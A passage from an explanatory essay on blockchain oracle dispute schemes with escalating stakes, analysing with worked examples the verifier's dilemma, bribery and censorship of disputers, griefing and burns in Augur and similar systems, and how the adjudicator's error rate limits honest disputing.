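The theorem assumes that finding out which side is right takes no work. The first person to dispute a false answer with a $10 stake earns $8. If it takes her $15 worth of time to check the answer, she won't bother, and the induction step fails in the first round when the tentative outcome is false. The higher rewards in later rounds don't help, because the stakes rise only if someone makes the first dispute. With a first stake above $18.75, the reward would exceed the value of her time, but checking would be worthwhile only if she already suspected that the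 answer was wrong.

### If the truth isn't common knowledge

Williams and Peterson define the true outcome as the one that is common knowledge when someone asks the question. Everyone must know it, know that everyone knows it, and so on. If no outcome meets this standard, the true outcome is "Invalid". Suppose a company sells bitcoin on 31 May and keeps quiet about it until mid-June. If someone asks on 1 June whether it sold any by the end of May, Yes is a false outcome under this definition, even though the sale took place.

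Some questions divide honest people even when all the facts are public. The forum post *Forking in effort-intensive Schelling game systems* describes an Augur market on which party would control the US House of Representatives after the midterm elections, where the literal wording of the question and its spirit pointed to different answers. Both sides may then expect to win the ruling. A person who posts $20,480 in the last round stands to gain $8,192 or lose the whole stake, so, ignoring earlier stakes, she should post it if she thinks her chance of winning is above about 71%. Two sides that are each 80% sure will both keep raising until the adjudicator has to decide. The proof fails in this last round because it assumes that everybody predicts the same ruling.

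Even very small doubts can matter. Mueller-Frank and Xiong (2025), in *On the Robustness of Blockchain-Based Oracle Mechanisms*, study what happens when people almost have common knowledge. They suggest that an attacker might spread doubt about what happened or about what other people know. They ask whether an oracle still gets the truth in every "continuous" equilibrium, meaning one in which people's behaviour changes only slightly when their knowledge falls slightly short of common knowledge.

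No oracle passes this test if it pays in a currency whose price is unaffected by false answers, because everyone could always report Yes, whatever they know, and nobody would gain by deviating. Paying in the oracle's own token can help if the token is worth more when the oracle's answers are true. But when everyone reports at the same time, any oracle that passes has at least one participant who can keep the true answer from being certain to win.

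Mueller-Frank and Xiong avoid this by having people vote one after another, with each voter seeing the earlier votes. Each receives one token for matching the outcome, and no single voter can stop the vote from reaching the truth. Stake escalation also has people move in turn, but their proof doesn't extend to doubling stakes. It also assumes that a lie lowers the token's price. This requires people outside the vote to recognise the lie and pay less for the token, so they act as a final adjudicator.

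### If someone wants the ruling for its own sake

Augur, where the final adjudicator is a fork, offers weak evidence for the theorem's prediction that nobody would call the adjudicator. The platform went live in 2018, and in *REP Jumps 50% in a Week*, Omelchenko quotes the developer Micah Zoltu as saying that nobody had ever triggered a fork because doing so is unprofitable by design. But Augur had no active markets by the time of the article, so there was little to lie about.

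Zoltu then collected 200,000 REP from people who were willing to lose it to trigger a fork. They wanted to test the mechanism and clear out token holders who had stopped paying attention. The Defiant's *Augur Unveils Augur Lituus To Solve Prediction Markets’ Biggest Unanswered Question* describes the fork that followed, over a market about NASA's Artemis II moon mission. The contributors were not irrational, but the payoffs in the proof don't include motives like theirs or those of a determined griefer.

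### Paying people not to dispute

So far each person has acted alone. Williams and Peterson also consider a liar who can make binding deals, for example through a smart contract that pays people if nobody disputes his answer. A potential disputer in round *k* could earn *a*·2^*k*·*d* by disputing, so she will want at least that much to stay silent. If *n* people or separate groups hold enough tokens to dispute, the liar must pay at least:

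*a* · 2^*k* · *d* · *n*

A deal to buy someone's silence about a false answer cannot work if the price exceeds everything the buyer could gain from that answer. The price of each person's silence doubles with every round, so Williams and Peterson identify the first round as the weakest.

In the running example, the first round is very weak. Each person's silence costs $8, so a $1 million lie is unprofitable only if there are more than 125,000 potential disputers. In round eleven, silence costs $8,192 per person, so 123 potential disputers would be enough. But the liar needs only one round to pass without a dispute, and he can choose the cheapest. With 10,000 potential disputers, the first stake would have to be above $125 to protect the first round.

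Later rounds can be less safe, because *n* counts only people who can afford the stake. If 10,000 people hold at least $20 in tokens, a liar must pay $80,000 to keep them all silent in the first round. If only five of them hold $20,480, keeping those five silent in round eleven costs $40,960. The total rises from one round to the next only if the number of people who can afford to dispute falls by less than half. But in a scheme like Reality.eth, where anyone with the money can dispute, a liar can't easily list the people he has to pay.

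The attacker may not need such a list if he can block their disputes instead. Williams and Peterson assume that nobody can censor the blockchain, and note that without this assumption a false answer could survive because disputes never arrive. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* models an attacker who bribes the people who choose which transactions go into each block. Each time the defender tries to make a move, the attacker can pay to keep it out of that block, or let it through and save his money. The defender can respond by offering a higher fee for inclusion. The cost of silencing a dispute then depends on how long the attacker can outbid the defender. Thousands of willing disputers offer little protection if none can get a transaction through before the round ends.

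## Whether anyone will check claims and call the adjudicator

If checking a claim costs anything, the success of Williams and Peterson's scheme leads to the *verifier's dilemma*. When nobody lies, people who check claims earn nothing, so they stop checking. A liar can then post a false answer for $10, and nobody will call the adjudicator, however reliable it is.

The lack of reward for checking has already caused trouble on real blockchains. The people who add new blocks should also check one another's blocks, but nobody pays them to do it, and checking takes time they could spend competing to add the next block. Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, blame this dilemma for a split that temporarily disrupted Bitcoin in July 2015.

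### The inspection game

Game theorists model the dilemma as an *inspection game*. Suppose checking the first answer in the running example takes $2 worth of the checker's time, and she will win any dispute over a false answer. Each cell shows the checker's payoff first and the answerer's second.

| | False answer | True answer |
|---|---|---|
| She checks | Gains $8; loses $10 | Loses $2; gains nothing |
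| She doesn't check | Gains nothing; gains $1 million | Gains nothing; gains nothing |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the checker always checks, the claimant never lies, so the checker should stop checking. But once the checker never checks, the claimant always lies, so the checker should start again. The only equilibrium is a mixed one, in which each chooses at random, at a rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain by switching.

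If a share *π* of first answers is false, checking earns her 10*π* − 2 dollars on average. This is zero when *π* is 20%, so below that rate she does better not to check. If she checks with probability *α*, a lie costs him $10 with that probability and otherwise earns him $1 million. He breaks even when *α* is 99.999%.

Mamageishvili and Felten (2023), in *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators*, solve the general case. Let *k* be the cost of checking, *R* the answerer's stake, *L* what the checker loses if a lie gets through, and *V* the outside prize:

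*π* = *k* / (*R* + *L*)  and  *α* = *V* / (*V* + *R*)

In the running example, *L* is zero because a stranger has nothing at stake until she disputes an answer. One in five first answers is then a lie, but the stranger misses so few of these lies that only about one final answer in 500,000 is false.

In equilibrium the checker earns nothing on average, so she has no reason to check 99.999% of answers instead of 99%. If she checked only 99%, a liar would earn about $10,000 per lie on average.

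A larger first stake doesn't fix this. With a stake of $1,000, only 0.2% of first answers are false, but the checker skips one answer in 1,000, up from one in 100,000, so about one final answer in 500,000 is still false. Mamageishvili and Felten also conclude that increasing the reward for catching lies makes people check less, because it leaves fewer lies to catch.

People have more reason to check claims if they have something to lose. Someone who would lose a $90 bet if a false answer became final should check whenever more than 2% of answers are false, since 2/(10 + 90) is 2%. Landis (2023), in *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups*, finds that checkers with little or no stake of their own would almost never look for errors. But the possible $90 loss gives the bettor a reason to check only if she doubts that anyone else will.

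For the same reason, adding more checkers can backfire. Mamageishvili and Felten give an example with $1 billion to steal, a $1 million stake for the person making the claim and a $100,000 stake for each checker. A single checker checks 99.9% of the time. With twelve, each checks about 44% of the time, and false claims become almost six times as common, although the chance that at least one checks stays the same. Having many potential disputers makes it expensive to bribe them all to stay silent, but it also gives each of them a reason to leave the checking to someone else.

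### Planted errors

Truebit, the system that Teutsch and Reitwießner describe, pays people to run computations too large for Ethereum, and plants errors to give others a reason to check the results. Teutsch and Reitwießner also considered paying people simply to check, but a checker could take the money without looking. Paying only for errors found, without planting any, would attract nobody who expects no errors.

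The solver, who runs the computation, prepares one correct and one incorrect solution and commits to both in coded form. A random draw then determines which one the solver submits, and on average it is the incorrect one in one task out of a thousand. Checkers can't see the result of the draw. Anyone who challenges a planted error wins a jackpot, and the solver must then reveal the correct solution so that the customer still gets it.

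If a check costs $2, the jackpot must be at least $2,000. A reward that size makes checking worthwhile when only 0.1% of answers are false, compared with 20% for a $10 reward. Customers pay for the jackpots through a tax, which Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate at 500% to 5,000% of the cost of the computation, or $10 to $100 on a $2 task.

Jackpots also create new ways to cheat. To stop people from claiming several shares under different names, Truebit halves the total jackpot with each additional challenge. An attacker can therefore find a planted error and challenge it a hundred times, shrinking the jackpot to almost nothing. If honest checkers conclude that jackpots no longer pay and leave, the attacker can then submit a false result.

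To defend against this, Teutsch and Reitwießner propose that checkers ignore such events and pick tasks at random. They calculate that with an average of five honest checkers per task, a lie has a better than 99% chance of being caught. The exact bound on its chance of escape is about 0.67%. With $1 million to gain, that chance could still be worth up to $6,700 to the liar, so deterring him would take a deposit of roughly that size, and $10 would be far too little.

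Another attack is to publish the secret numbers behind the draw. Checkers can then see that no error was planted and may not examine the solution. Truebit responds by cancelling the solution, destroying half the cheat's deposit and giving the other half to whoever reports the leak.

*A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) proposes dropping planted errors. Several people would run each computation, and each would submit evidence, tied to their own secret, that they had run it themselves. The system could then pay them for doing the work whether or not there was an error to find. This suits computations, which leave a record of intermediate steps, but it is hard to see what the equivalent would be for researching an election result.

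### Paying people to watch

Mamageishvili and Felten propose a different way to pay for checking, which tests whether watchers are doing it. Whoever makes a claim first publishes a random challenge. Each watcher combines the challenge with her secret key and the result she has computed to learn whether she must post a short message. She can't tell whether she must post without knowing the result. She loses her stake if she responds incorrectly and receives a payment if she posts correctly.

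Suppose checking costs $2, posting costs $1, and a correct post pays $101. A watcher then needs to be called on slightly more than 2% of the time to cover her costs and what her stake could have earned elsewhere. The system pays each watcher an average of just over $2 per claim. If the stake or payment is large enough, every watcher does best to check every claim, so the equilibrium no longer depends on watchers choosing at random whether to check. *Proof of Diligence* (2024) criticises the version without such payments for offering only probabilistic security.

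But the test would work badly for a Yes or No question, because a watcher could calculate whether she would have to post for each answer. If each answer has a 2% chance of requiring her to post, then for about 96% of questions neither would, and she could skip the research. Mamageishvili and Felten designed the test for computations, which have far too many possible results to try them all.

### Random audits

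The scheme could also send some claims to the final adjudicator at random, even if no one disputes them. Economists have studied a similar problem, called *costly state verification*, since Robert Townsend's work in 1979. In a typical case, a lender can't see how much a borrower has earned but can pay to find out. If each report either always or never triggers an investigation, the best contract resembles ordinary debt, in which the borrower owes a fixed sum and the lender investigates only when the borrower says he can't pay it. In 1989, Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png showed that investigating at random can do better, and that people who are audited and found honest should be rewarded.

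These models assume that the auditor keeps her promise to audit. If she can break it, the verifier's dilemma returns, because an auditor who expects honest reports has no reason to pay for an investigation. A smart contract can make the promise credible by selecting claims for audit automatically.

Random audits work well when the gain from cheating is small. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) considers a company that customers pay to run a particular AI model and that could secretly run a cheaper one. On average, the company doesn't profit from cheating if the audit rate times the amount of stake it would forfeit is at least what it saves by cheating. If cheating saves one cent per query and an audit that catches it costs the company its whole stake, a $1 stake is enough when 1% of queries are audited.

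In the running example the gain is $1 million. If an audit always finds the truth, lying is unprofitable only when the audit rate is at least *V*/(*V* + *S*), where *S* is the liar's stake. At $20,000 per ruling, this gives:

| Stake | Audit rate needed | Average cost per claim |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 99.999% | $20,000 |
| $1 million | 50% | $10,000 |
| $19 million | 5% | $1,000 |
| $99 million | 1% | $200 |

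Dispute-triggered rulings are much cheaper if somebody is watching. If one watcher costs $2 per claim and one claim in a thousand reaches the adjudicator, the average cost is $22 per claim. But audits still happen after everybody has stopped watching.

Some designs for checking AI outputs combine voluntary challenges with random checks. In *TAO* (2025), anyone can challenge a result at their own expense, and the system also sends some results to a randomly chosen committee. If 5% of results are checked in one of these ways, and checking has an error rate of 0.1%, the chance of detection is 4.995%. *EigenAI* (2026) adds "light audits", in which a few randomly chosen participants rerun a computation but cannot take anyone's stake. These audits can deter cheating only if someone who finds an error then starts a full challenge.

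### Challenges in the laboratory

Even people who know a claim is false may not challenge it. Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2014), in *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight*, tested a mechanism from economic theory that relies on the threat of a challenge. A seller makes a good for a buyer. Both know what it is worth, but no court can find out. The buyer reports the good's value, which sets the price, and the seller can accept the report or challenge it.

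A challenged buyer pays a fine of 250 and receives an offer to buy the good for slightly more than the value he reported. If he told the truth, he would lose money by buying, so he should refuse. If he lied, he should accept, and the seller then receives the fine. If he refuses, there is no sale and the seller also pays a fine of 250. In theory, sellers challenge only lies, so buyers always tell the truth.

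Suppose the good is worth 260 and the buyer reports 240, which lowers the price from 190 to 175. If the seller challenges, the buyer can still buy the good for 245. Refusing costs the buyer 15 but the seller 745, so the seller should challenge only if he thinks the buyer is at least 57% likely to accept.

Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021), in *Online Appendix for Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, report 460 trades in the main experiment, with 46 pairs trading in each of ten rounds. Sellers challenged only about a quarter of buyers' small lies. Buyers refused the offer that followed in 56 of these 64 challenges, as most sellers had expected. When participants could later choose whether to use the mechanism, buyers opted out 58% of the time.

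The researchers then tried several changes:

| Version | Trades | Truthful reports | Small lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 460 | About 34% | 57% |
| More training | 400 | 64% | 22% |
| Lower prices for buyers | 260 | 49% | 16% |
| Lower prices and a fine of 80 | 200 | 35% | 14% |
| Seller also reports the value | 400 | 76% | 6% |

The remaining reports were larger lies or overstatements. Extra training, which included practice against a computer that always maximised its own earnings, helped a lot, so confusion was part of the problem. But even trained buyers refused about half of the offers that followed a justified challenge. Fehr and colleagues explain this as retaliation, since buyers gave up a little money to hurt the seller who had cost them a fine. With the smaller fine, many buyers feared that sellers would challenge even a truthful report, so they reported the lowest possible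 value and accepted the consequences.

The last version did best. The buyer and seller report at the same time, and if they disagree, the seller pays a fine before he decides whether to challenge. Because he has already paid, a challenge puts less of his money at risk. With the original fines, he would need only a 35% chance that the buyer will accept for a challenge to be worthwhile.

A disputer in a stake-escalation scheme is better off than these sellers, because a liar can't veto the adjudicator's ruling. But the liar can still retaliate by raising the stakes, so people who can't afford a long dispute may let a small lie pass.

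Chen, Holden and colleagues (*Getting Dynamic Implementation to Work*, 2023) developed a different mechanism based on simultaneous reports. In their experiments, it produced more truthful reports and less waste than various earlier designs, and people were willing to use it when they had a choice.

*A Solomonic Solution to Ownership Disputes* (Gans and Holden, 2022) illustrates a simple version with the biblical story of two women who claim the same baby. Each woman says who the mother is. If they name the same woman, she gets the baby. If they disagree, both pay a fine, and one of them, chosen at random beforehand, reports again. If her new report matches the other woman's, the baby goes to the woman they both name, and the other woman gets her fine back. Otherwise the baby goes to a third party.

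The real mother would rather see the baby go to a third party than to the liar, so she never gives in. The liar doesn't care who gets the baby if she can't have it, so even a very small fine is enough to make telling the truth at the start her best choice. If she would pay to spite the mother, the fine must be larger.

This works without an adjudicator because the two women want different things depending on which of them is the mother. Two strangers with money on Yes and No each want their own side to win whatever the truth is, so the mechanism has no such difference to use.

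### Slight doubts about the facts

The mechanism that Fehr and colleagues tested also has a theoretical weakness. Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012) show in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* that it can fail to produce even approximately truthful reports if people have the slightest doubt about the facts.

Suppose the buyer and seller have each seen strong but imperfect evidence that a good is worth 260, but the buyer reports 100. A seller who expects buyers to be honest may conclude that this one has seen evidence of a low value. Such a buyer would refuse the offer and leave the seller with a fine, so the seller doesn't challenge the report, and a buyer who foresees this can lie safely.

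Aghion and colleagues extend the warning to any mechanism that works in stages, if its goal fails a condition called Maskin monotonicity. Roughly, an outcome that is right in one situation must stay right in any other where nobody likes it less compared with the alternatives. *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016) notes that many ordinary goals fail this condition, such as paying more to workers with better offers elsewhere. That paper considers a narrower set of doubts, in which each person knows their own preferences better than anyone else does. This assumption is reasonable for a buyer valuing a good, but it doesn't help much with an election result, which nobody knows in the way they know their own preferences.

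Chen and colleagues prove that their own mechanism withstands small doubts. A trusted adjudicator who investigates independently also helps, because a disputer then must predict only what the adjudicator will find, without guessing what the liar has seen. But if the adjudicator is itself a vote, each voter must guess what the others believe, and small doubts can matter again.

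## Setting the stakes to the cost of the adjudicator

An honest person who spots a lie still has to decide whether correcting it will be profitable. If the dispute goes to a ruling, somebody must pay the $20,000, and the obvious source is the liar's forfeited stakes. The stakes therefore have to grow large enough to pay for the adjudicator, but not so large that honest people can't match them. A designer controls this with the size of the first stake, how fast stakes grow, and the threshold at which a dispute goes to a ruling.

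### Growth and return

Suppose two sides take turns posting stakes, each *r* times the last. The last disputer posts a stake of *B* to overturn a stake of *B*/*r*. If she wins, she collects that stake, so her return is 1/*r*. Her side as a whole earns the same return, because each of the liar's stakes is 1/*r* of the honest stake that answered it. If an honest person gave the first answer, that opening stake lowers the side's return by a tiny amount. The return is 50% if stakes double, 33% if they triple, and 10% if they grow tenfold.

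Steeper schedules take fewer rounds. Starting from $10, stakes that double each round need eleven rounds to pass $20,000, while stakes that grow tenfold need only four. Stakes that grew by a fifth each round would return 83%, but they would need 42 rounds to pass $20,000.

Williams and Peterson reject the limiting case, a 10,000-fold jump, because it pays only 0.01%. If the disputer could earn 10% a year elsewhere, locking up her money for nine hours would cost her more than she stood to win.

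A designer can also save time by raising the first stake. If the first stake is $1,000 and each dispute doubles it, the stake passes $20,000 after five disputes. But then anyone answering even an uncontroversial question must put up $1,000. Williams and Peterson advise designers to keep this tradeoff in mind, because the longest possible wait for an answer grows with the gap between the first stake and the threshold.

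### Paying for the ruling out of the losing stakes

So far in the running example, whoever called the adjudicator paid the $20,000 fee. Suppose instead that the fee comes out of the forfeited stakes, and the winning side shares what is left or pays any shortfall.

With a threshold of $20,000, the $20,480 posted in the eleventh dispute starts the ruling. But if the liar gave the first answer, this is an honest person's stake, which she will get back. The liar has staked only

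10 + 40 + 160 + 640 + 2,560 + 10,240 = $13,650,

which doesn't cover the fee. The table shows what happens if the ruling starts later. In each row the honest side posts the last stake, so the liar gave the first answer in the odd-numbered rows and an honest person gave it in the even-numbered ones. The waits are for one-day and seven-day rounds that all run to their full length, and they leave out the time the ruling takes.

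| Last dispute | Last stake | Liar forfeits | Honest side staked | Left after the fee | Return | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11th | $20,480 | $13,650 | $27,300 | −$6,350 | −23% | 11 or 77 days |
| 12th | $40,960 | $27,300 | $54,610 | $7,300 | 13% | 12 or 84 days |
| 13th | $81,920 | $54,610 | $109,220 | $34,610 | 32% | 13 or 91 days |
| 14th | $163,840 | $109,220 | $218,450 | $89,220 | 41% | 14 or 98 days |

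If the ruling starts at the eleventh dispute, a newcomer who posts the $20,480 stake loses about $4,800 even if she wins, assuming the honest side splits the shortfall in proportion to their stakes. Someone who had already posted the earlier $6,820 on the true answer would do slightly better to continue, since she would lose $6,350 by winning and $6,820 by stopping. But she would have to lock up another $20,480 to save $470, and any doubt about the ruling would deter her.

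The honest side does better if the liar posts the stake that triggers the ruling, because the liar then has more to forfeit. A designer therefore only has to worry about the cases in the table.

For long disputes with doubling stakes, the honest side's total is about 4/3 of the final stake *B*, and the liar's is about 2/3 of it. The return on stake after paying the adjudication cost *C* is therefore

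*a* = ½ − 3*C* / 4*B*.

Honest disputers break even if *B* is 1.5 times the adjudication cost, or $30,000. To earn a 40% return, they need *B* to be 7.5 times the cost, or $150,000. Because the stakes move in steps, these amounts round up to $40,960 and $163,840 in practice.

The fee makes steep schedules look worse. Each row below gives the first final stake at which the liar's losses cover $20,000.

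| Growth per round | Disputes | Final stake | Honest side staked | Return after the fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 12 | $40,960 | $54,610 | 13% |
| 3 times | 8 | $65,610 | $73,810 | 6% |
| 10 times | 5 | $1 million | $1.01 million | 8% |

Increasing the stakes tenfold each round takes seven fewer rounds but requires honest people to raise a million dollars. With a 10,000-fold increase, winning the single $100,000 dispute provides only $10 towards the fee, and the next stake would be $1 billion.

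Reality.eth has no threshold, because anyone can pay for a ruling at any time before the answer becomes final. Suppose an honest answerer opened with $10 and the liar has just posted $20,480. She would have to post $40,960 to reach a twelfth-dispute threshold, but in Reality.eth she can pay the $20,000 fee instead. If she posted all the honest stakes herself, she gains $7,300 either way, ignoring the small share of winnings that newer versions destroy. But paying the fee requires $33,650 in total instead of $54,610, which raises her return from 13% to 22%. When one person can pay the adjudicator's fee, letting people call the adjudicator directly reduces the money honest disputers have to put up.

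Some systems base their stakes on the cost of a dispute. For example, Optimism, an optimistic rollup that runs on Ethereum, sets stakes in gas, the unit in which Ethereum charges for computing work. Optimism's *Bond Incentives* sets the first stake at 400,000 gas, about double the cost of responding to an opening claim, and later stakes rise to as much as 300 million gas. The rule converts gas to ETH at a fixed price, so stakes range from 0.08 to 60 ETH. Optimism's *Incentivizing Honesty and Participation in the OP Stack's Fault Proof System* explains that the fixed price is usually well above the average gas price, so that an honest player's reward still covers her costs if fees rise during the dispute.

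This works because a computer can estimate in advance how much gas a response will use. The cost of a jury or a panel of experts is harder to estimate, and the cost of the disruption caused by a fork is harder still.

### Augur's formula

Augur's stakes don't simply double. *Augur* calculates each one from the stakes already posted:

new stake = 2 × (all stakes so far) − 3 × (stakes already on that answer).

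Suppose the first report stakes 1 REP on Yes. Disputing it in favour of No costs 2 × 1 − 0 = 2 REP. The total staked is now 3 REP, with 1 on Yes, so switching back to Yes costs 2 × 3 − 3 × 1 = 3 REP. The next stakes are 6, 12 and 24 REP.

The formula ensures that after every successful dispute, the new tentative outcome has exactly twice as much staked on it as all the other answers combined. In the example, Yes leads by 4 to 2, then No by 8 to 4, then Yes by 16 to 8. Whenever the dispute stops, the losing stakes equal half the winning ones. Augur destroys 20% of the losing stakes and gives the winners the rest, so they always earn 40% on their stakes. With plain doubling, the losing stakes are between 40% and 50% of the winning ones after the first dispute, depending on how long it lasts and who started.

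A dispute that brings in a third answer, such as Invalid, costs more because there is no existing stake on that answer to subtract. With a total of 6 REP staked on Yes and No, backing Invalid costs 12 REP. Stakes therefore grow most slowly when the same two answers keep replacing each other, and Augur's limit of 20 dispute rounds is based on this case. If the first stake is the minimum of 0.35 REP, the twentieth dispute in this case costs about 275,250 REP. That is just enough to cause a fork, which happens when a single stake reaches 2.5% of all REP, or 275,000 out of 11 million.

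Augur fixes its threshold as a share of the tokens, so the threshold's value in dollars moves with the price of REP. Tyrone Williams (2026), in *Augur (REP) Trading 7.5% Lower Over Last 7 Days*, gave a price of about $0.88 in early June 2026, which makes 275,000 REP worth about $242,000. Omelchenko puts the token's 2016 peak above $340, and at that price the same stake would have been worth over $93 million. The disruption a fork causes surely doesn't vary this much. A threshold that is reasonable at one price can be too expensive for honest disputers at a higher price and may not deter anybody at a lower one.

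### Griefing

A ruling can also cost the caller too little, which invites griefing. Designers sometimes measure this by a griefing factor, the damage an attacker does to others for each dollar he spends. *An analysis of griefs and griefing factors* (George, 2023) studies such measures. If a $10 lie could force other people to pay for a $20,000 ruling, the griefing factor would be 2,000.

In the running example, a griefer who keeps backing No until the eleventh dispute loses $13,650 and leaves the honest side $6,350 short. He does 47 cents of damage for every dollar he loses, and also causes delay. If the ruling starts at the twelfth dispute instead, he pays the whole fee and the honest side makes a profit. A final stake high enough to reward honest disputers therefore also prevents a griefer who only backs the wrong answer from making them bear part of the fee, though he can still cause delay.

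The fee doesn't measure all the harm. *Augur* calls forking "the nuclear option". An Augur fork can last 60 days and settles only one market. Meanwhile, nobody can finalise any other disputed or unsettled market, wallets and exchanges have to update their software, and every holder has to move their tokens to one of the new versions. This harm falls on people who had no part in the dispute, and no share of the stakes compensates them.

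### Why schemes destroy part of the stakes

A griefer can do better by staking on No from one account and on Yes from another until the ruling starts. If winners collected all the losing stakes, she would get her money back, so Williams and Peterson destroy, or "burn", part of those stakes.

The burn has to be large enough to deter griefing. Suppose a scheme charges no fee, burns 20% of the losing stakes, and has the adjudicator rule at the eleventh dispute. A griefer posts all $40,950 in stakes herself, on both sides, and her losing account forfeits $13,650. The scheme burns $2,730 of this, so she loses $2,730 while imposing $20,000 of costs on everyone else, a griefing factor of about seven. Her loss would match the $20,000 only if the final stake were at least $150,000.

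That is also the final stake at which honest disputers earn 40% after paying the fee, because in both cases 20% of the losing stakes has to equal the adjudication cost. A scheme whose adjudicator charges a fee doesn't need to burn another 20%, since a griefer who plays both sides can't recover the money whether it is burned or paid as a fee. At the fourteenth dispute, 20% of the liar's $109,220 is $21,844, which covers the ruling with a little left over.

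There are two reasons to burn something anyway. First, a griefer might control the adjudicator or have a deal with it, in which case the fee comes back to her. Second, most disputes end before any ruling, so nobody pays a fee. Without a burn, someone could dispute her own answers at no cost, just to delay a result. This is why Augur, like Williams and Peterson, burns stakes even when a dispute stops early.

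Plain doubling leaves a small gap that lets someone delay the outcome for free. Suppose the stakes are $10 on Yes, $20 on No and $40 on Yes, and Yes wins. The 40% return on the winning $50 uses up the whole $20 losing stake, so Williams and Peterson's rule burns nothing. Someone who posted all three stakes has caused two extra rounds of delay and lost no money. Augur's formula closes the gap because it always leaves exactly half as much on the losing side as on the winning side. With stakes of 1, 2 and 3, the burn is 0.4.

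Reality.eth describes a related problem with questions nobody disputes. An asker who attaches a bounty and then answers her own question gets the bounty back. A malicious user could therefore post thousands of correctly answered questions to make it hard for honest users to find the one with a false answer. To prevent this, Reality.eth lets arbitrators charge a fee for each question. This has the same weakness as a fee for rulings, since the attacker might run the arbitrator herself. The white paper therefore suggests that websites hide questions whose arbitrators are unknown or charge too little.

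A griefer who stakes on both sides of an Augur dispute can lose only the amount burned, rather than the losing side's whole stake. If a dispute starts at 0.35 REP and goes to the twentieth round, the two sides together stake about 550,500 REP, or 5% of the supply. The losing side stakes about 183,500 REP of this, worth some $161,000 at the June 2026 price and close to the 200,000 REP that Zoltu raised to cause Augur's fork. But a griefer who staked on both sides would also receive about 146,800 new REP as the 40% reward for backing the true answer. She would lose only about 36,700 REP, or $32,000, provided that REP on the true side of the fork kept its value. That seems cheap for freezing an entire platform for up to 60 days, though she would need about $480,000 worth of tokens up front.

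### What honest people can raise

Raising the final stake can pay disputers better or deter griefers, but it also requires honest people to find more money. If they can't, a false answer becomes final without reaching the adjudicator.

Augur lets anyone contribute any amount towards a dispute, and everyone who contributes to a winning one earns the same 40%. If contributions don't reach the required sum in time, everyone gets their tokens back. A $40,960 stake is more than most individuals can afford, but 500 people could raise it with about $82 each. Liars can pool their money too, but they have to persuade others to join a side that will lose if the ruling is correct.

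Pooling takes time, so Augur slows the dispute down as the stakes rise. Below 0.02% of all REP, or 2,200 tokens, a new round begins as soon as someone fills the previous stake. Above that, the next round waits for a new weekly window. A dispute that starts at 0.35 REP can run through its first thirteen stakes quickly, and the waiting starts with the fourteenth. The delay is meant to avoid what *Augur* calls a "critical failure mode", in which a false answer wins because honest people didn't have time to raise the money. According to Omelchenko, Zoltu expected the disputes leading to Augur's fork to take 12 to 20 weeks, while Augur later described an eight-week escalation.

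Long disputes also lock up capital. In the twelfth-dispute case, with seven-day rounds and a ruling that takes 60 days, the first $10 is locked up for 144 days, but three quarters of the honest side's money goes in with the last stake. If the honest side could earn 10% a year on its money elsewhere, the wait costs it about $970, which the $7,300 profit easily covers. Augur reduces this cost by paying people with money in disputes a share of the platform's fees. Deposits required just to take part also lock up capital. Arbitrum's *BoLD economics of disputes* says proposers can withdraw theirs only after the system confirms their latest claim.

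Price changes matter more when the stakes are in a volatile token. REP rose by more than 50% in one week in October 2025 and fell by 7.5% in a week the following June. A disputer who buys REP to earn 13% and can't sell it for two months is mostly betting on the price of REP.

Systems that check computations also need stakes high enough to deter attackers but low enough for honest people to pay. Cartesi, which develops one of these systems, warns that an attacker can pose as many participants and exhaust the defender's resources. Higher stakes make this harder, but they also limit who can afford to defend the system. *The Dave Fraud-Proof Algorithm*, which presents a design from Cartesi, compares what would happen in several systems if an attacker burned 1 million ETH. Optimism's design has a stake of only 0.08 ETH, but an honest defender would have to spend 1 million ETH to answer every false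 claim. Arbitrum's stake is 3,600 ETH, and the defender would spend 150,000 ETH. Defending a system may therefore be very expensive even when the stake is low, and a defender who runs out of money loses, which lets the attacker take everything the system holds.

### Bounds on the final stake

For a scheme with two answers and stakes that double, these requirements put the following limits on the final stake *B*:

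- To leave honest winners a profit after the fee, *B* must be above 1.5 times the adjudication cost, or $30,000 in the running example. For a 40% return it must be at least 7.5 times the cost, or $150,000.
- To deter a griefer who plays both sides when there is a 20% burn and no fee, *B* must be above 7.5 times whatever forcing a ruling is worth to her.
- For honest people to reach the ruling, *B* can be at most about three quarters of what they can raise in time, since their earlier stakes use up the rest.
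- For the answer to arrive in time, *B* can be no larger than the available rounds allow. Each doubling of *B* adds one round.

These limits can rule out every possible stake. The first and third are compatible only if honest people can raise more than $40,000, which is twice the adjudication cost. Because stakes move in steps, they actually need $54,610 in the running example. If they can raise $100,000, they can afford a twelfth dispute but not a thirteenth, and must accept a return of 13%. If they can raise only $30,000, no threshold works, and the designer needs a cheaper adjudicator or another way to pay for one. All of this assumes that the adjudicator always rules correctly. If it sometimes errs, the return must also make up for the true cases that honest disputers lose, so the final stake must be even higher.

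## How the adjudicator's error rate limits honesty below it

Williams and Peterson assume that people expect an honest ruling, but every real adjudicator makes mistakes. Adding the error rate (*e*) to their payoffs gives two limits, both derived here. If *e* is above the *disputer's bound*, honest people lose money on average by disputing lies. If *e* is above the *liar's bound*, a liar does better by pushing the lie to a ruling than by giving up.

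### The disputer's bound

Suppose No is the tentative outcome, Yes is true, and a newcomer can trigger the ruling by staking *B* on Yes. She gains *aB* if the adjudicator rules correctly and loses *B* if it doesn't. Disputing pays on average only if (1 − *e*)*aB* is greater than *eB*, which simplifies to

*e* < *a* / (1 + *a*).

When stakes double, an honest participant who wins earns 50% of her stake, so she won't take part if the adjudicator errs more than 33% of the time. The limit is 25% for stakes that triple and 9% for stakes that grow tenfold. It is the same whether she stakes $20 or $20,000, because her possible gain and loss are both proportional to her stake.

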